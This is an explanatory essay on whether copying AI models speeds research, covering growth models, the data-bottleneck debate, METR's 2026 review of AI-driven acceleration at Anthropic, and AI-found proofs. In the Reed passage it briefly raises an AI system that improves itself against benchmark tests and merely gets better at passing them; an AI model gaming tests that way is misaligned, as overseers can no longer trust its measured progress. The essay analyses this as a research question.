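In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues instead measured how much progress each researcher produces. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For the whole US economy, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Their measure counts progress in percentages, so going from one billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from 2,000 to 4,000, although it adds 500,000 times as many. The figure for the whole economy also leaves out discoveries that never affect measured output, such as most of pure mathematics.

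In a 2009 paper on American inventors, the economist Benjamin Jones found that the age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, while teams were growing and inventors were switching fields less often. Jones attributes these trends to the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Age at first patent indicates how long inventors take to reach the frontier of a field, but it doesn't measure how valuable their inventions are.

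### Train once, run many copies

Copying a trained model avoids most of that burden. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI worked out how this could affect the growth of output. A company pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. With more chips, the company can both run more copies and train a better model.

Let T be the computing used to train the model, I the computing used to run copies of it, and f(T, I) the output. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so

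f(T, I) = g(T) × I

for some function g. The other is that a developer can trade training against running. A model trained with x times less computing can match the original if it gets x^c times as much while running, for instance to make many attempts and keep the best:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

This holds for any x, so we can set x equal to T. The right-hand side becomes f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first assumption. Since g(1) is a fixed number, output is proportional to I × T^c.

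Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a company that doubles the computing it uses both for training and for running copies gets four times the output. A company that doubled its human workforce would get only twice the output, unless someone also improved its methods.

Growth accelerates if the copies can make more chips. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplified economy, half of all chips train models and the other half run copies that produce chips. With c at 1 and both training and the stock of chips starting at 1, the equations have an exact solution. The stock doubles after 1.05 units of time, again after another 0.65, and a third time after another 0.43. It would become infinite after 3.14 units, so the assumptions must fail before then.

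The model's assumptions can fail. Developers can usually trade computing for training (T) against computing for running the model (I) only over a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output still grows faster than computing if the trade works only while T and I stay in similar proportion, but eventually even that must end. Otherwise a large enough company could produce a token with less than one arithmetic operation. The model also leaves out wear on chips and falling prices for what the copies produce. In the model, a million copies do a million times as much useful work as one, which won't be true of research if many of them try the same thing.

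This derivation doesn't require copies to learn from one another. The extra output comes from better training and from running more copies of the trained model. If a developer also trained on its deployed copies' experience, some of the computing used to run them would help improve the next model. The formula has no term for this effect, so we can't use it to estimate how much pooling the copies' experience would add.

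### What cheap transfer changes about research

Producing more with a known method is also different from finding a better one. Economists who study growth often describe the second process with an equation for ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

The left side is the rate at which new knowledge appears. The table defines each term and shows what happens to it when skills become easy to pass on.

| Term | Meaning | Effect of cheap transfer |
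|---|---|---|
| A | existing knowledge | none until somebody discovers something |
| L | number of capable researchers | rises as fast as the supply of chips allows |
| λ | how far extra researchers avoid duplicating work (1 means no duplication) | lower if copies think alike, higher if they share results |
| φ | how existing knowledge affects the search for more | none |
| δ | everything else, including the speed of experiments | none |

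A thousand times as many researchers would produce ideas a thousand times as fast if λ were 1, but only about 32 times as fast if λ were 0.5. Copies can raise λ by reading one another's results within seconds and so avoiding experiments that have already failed, but their similarity lowers λ.

How long faster growth lasts depends on φ. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth of knowledge, which is proportional to A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this falls as knowledge accumulates. Bloom and colleagues' results imply a φ of about 0.8 for computer chips and about −2 for the whole economy, if λ is 1. With a φ of −2, a thousandfold rise in the number of researchers would at first multiply growth by a thousand. But growth would then fall with the cube of knowledge, so it would be back at its old rate once knowledge had risen tenfold. With a φ of 0.8, it would not return to its old rate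 until knowledge had risen by a factor of 10¹⁵. The same supply of copied researchers could therefore speed up growth briefly in one field and for a very long time in another.

Growth can keep accelerating only if new knowledge also increases the supply of researchers, for example because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If L grows in proportion to A^m, the rate of discovery is proportional to A^(λm + φ), and percentage growth speeds up when λm + φ is greater than 1. If λ is 1, m must be above 0.2 for chips and above 3 for the economy. Nobody knows the right values for AI research, where developers have only a few years of data.

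Tom Cunningham and his colleagues model this feedback in a 2026 paper. Cunningham works with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to METR's *Notes*, the paper examines whether the effects could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits Cunningham with the point that even AI systems that do research on their own can face diminishing returns. A company would then use AI agents for the work they do best and still pay people for the rest. Many forecasts of explosive progress therefore depend on AI taking over an entire process. If one stage still needs people, the number of people limits how much the extra AI copies can contribute.

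### Experiments, practice and adoption

The term δ includes the time it takes to test an idea. In AI research, the test is often a training run, which extra machines can shorten only up to the critical batch size. In medicine, it may be a trial that lasts years.

Checking also takes people's time. Linford reports that agents at Meta wrote 220% more code but the company shipped only 36% more features. AI tools also found bugs in the database program PostgreSQL faster than its maintainers could repair them. Fixes to its current release rose from 724 to 1,169 in a year, which improved that release but delayed the next version.

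In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that organisations, workers and laws change slowly, so new abilities take decades to transform an economy. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until, decades later, they redesigned their buildings and work around many small motors. Adoption of AI is uneven. In a November 2026 roundup by Zvi Mowshowitz, Dean Ball of OpenAI says he still occasionally meets Fortune 100 firms that don't use coding agents.

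Slow adoption limits what AI does for the economy, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it would also stop a developer from building better AI in its own data centre, though this is not obvious. In his view, models get good at what they can practise, and for most work the material to practise on does not exist. Programmers have left an enormous record of the work itself, because code is text, while negotiators and managers have mostly left descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that needing a thousand times less data does not help a model if there is no data.

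Reed argues that simulations would not solve this, because an AI system can't tell whether it is improving at a task without access to real results. He cites a finding, also listed in METR's notes, that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. A system that improved itself against such tests might only get better at passing them. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) Reed also thinks some of the missing information depends on what customers, voters or opponents will do, so nobody can collect it until they act.

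Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that this underestimates better learning algorithms. The algorithm that trains a network to play chess can also train one to play Go, even though the chess network itself can't play Go. The transformer, a network design that researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. Automated researchers working in a data centre might therefore find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, and then gather the real-world data it needs in a few months.

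Forethought accepts that a lack of data would slow progress before and during such an explosion. One reason is that today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. No such material exists for a method an AI system has just invented, and adding a handful of AI-written papers to the next model's training data would not replace it, because current models need to see an idea in many contexts. Copying a model's file avoids this problem, but only as long as developers keep the old model. Another reason is that developers now improve their data by drawing on human experts. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples for itself, which is harder.

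According to Forethought, both handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress still speeds up. If successive improvements would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and each is still shorter than the last. But if, instead of taking 50% longer, each improvement also needs a 12-month trial, they take 22, 20 and 18.4 months, and none can take less than 12. Forethought's argument works best for AI research, where the experiments run on computers and developers can see the results of their own work. Reed's argument is stronger where the results depend on patients, markets or governments.

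Reed also doubts that researchers in a data centre could recognise the best learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Forethought answers that they would have some real tasks to check it against. Neither side has a direct test, because no such algorithm exists yet. But Forethought considers a shortage of data a plausible obstacle to automating AI research, and says that a limit on computing power could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

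### The measured pace in 2026

METR's time horizon, the most widely cited measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. The tasks mostly involve programming, where developers concentrate their efforts. They have also become too easy. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours". The measure therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the second half of the year.

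Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has grown by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures, including this index and METR's time horizons, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the change to reasoning models such as R1. Developers had found a better way to train models, and copying then spread the result.

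Anthropic's records suggest a more recent acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a developer so far. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and examined scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

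The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

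| Measure | Recent pace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | doubles about every 3.5 months | unreliable above 16 hours |
| Epoch AI's index | 14 to 15 points a year | does not separate the causes of progress |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | 1.9 times the earlier rate | covers easily checked tasks |
| Anthropic's index, all developers' models | 1.4 times the earlier rate | covers easily checked tasks |

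METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it called the 80% figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several of METR's other reservations. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

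Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

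Anthropic's own judgment changed quickly during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August the company put the acceleration below that level. In September it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, the company said it had met it, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

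Anthropic based that determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. There is a reasonable case for relying on forecasts, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

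In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

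Future measurements will also reflect a decision to slow down. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that each new model would get six more weeks of preparation before large-scale training (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*). The company will review the arrangement in January. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* says that Anthropic has moved the training of its next flagship model from November to January. The company will also not use a new model for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training, which directly limits how soon one generation can help build the next.

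None of these measurements isolates the effect of sharing skills. A higher score can come from more computing, better data, a human researcher's idea or an AI assistant's code. METR's 80% estimate covers all use of AI at Anthropic, so it combines the effect of running many copies of Claude with what a single copy would have contributed. METR learned that researchers mainly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions, so the estimate provides little evidence about whether agents pool what they learn. To measure the effect of sharing, a developer could give two similar research teams the same models and computing, and let the agents on only one team exchange notes or train on one another's work. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

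### Discoveries that people can check

Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of new knowledge, because the people who write the problems usually know the answers. For example, mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems to test AI systems. The best model solved about 5% of the hardest ones in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. This is a large gain in ability, but an answer that matches one already known adds nothing to mathematics.

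The problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test. There are more than a thousand, and many are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. GPT-5 had spread existing knowledge, which was useful but not a discovery. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced an argument for problem 728, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, turned it into a proof that a computer could check. Mathematicians knew of no earlier solution, though the argument built on known methods.

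On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs for Lean, a proof assistant. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is worth having. The other manuscripts need more checking, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. The Next Web reported that the collection included a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects, and that this proof had not gone through the standard procedure. The 722 manuscripts should therefore not all be counted as established discoveries, though even a fraction of them would be a large contribution for one system.

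In other fields the gains are uneven. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries up to August, before OpenAI released the manuscripts. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but the rate of improvement on optimisation problems had not changed dramatically. This difference may be partly because security flaws are fairly easy to confirm, since an attack either works or fails. Companies may also have made discoveries they kept private.

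### When people learn from the machines

People can learn from what machines discover, as Go professionals did after AlphaGo's victory, so machines could raise the rate of human knowledge accumulation, which comparisons of this kind usually treat as fixed. Minkyu Shin and his colleagues measured the professionals' improvement in more than 5.8 million moves, using a modern Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. After 2016, new kinds of moves became more common and more strongly associated with good decisions.

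To see how this happened, Sukwoong Choi and his colleagues compared 749,190 moves from before and after a strong Go program became available to the public. Afterwards, players made fewer and smaller mistakes, and their moves matched the program's more often. The improvement was greatest early in the game, when there are so many possibilities that human calculation helps least. Part of this could be memorisation, since players can learn openings by heart. But Shin's finding that players also departed from the program's choices suggests that some used its ideas to develop their own.

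In 2025 Lisa Schut and her colleagues published a small experiment in teaching people more difficult ideas, drawn from the chess program AlphaZero. They developed a method for finding concepts inside AlphaZero that rarely appear in human games, then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. All four found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often after studying its solutions to similar positions. Four players are too few to show how widely this would work, but the result suggests that people can acquire some of a network's tacit skill without access to its weights.

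Players still have to learn new ideas through practice, and not everyone benefits equally. Choi and colleagues found that younger Go professionals improved more than older ones. Once one player has learned an idea, however, others can learn it from that player's games, so it enters human culture in the usual way.
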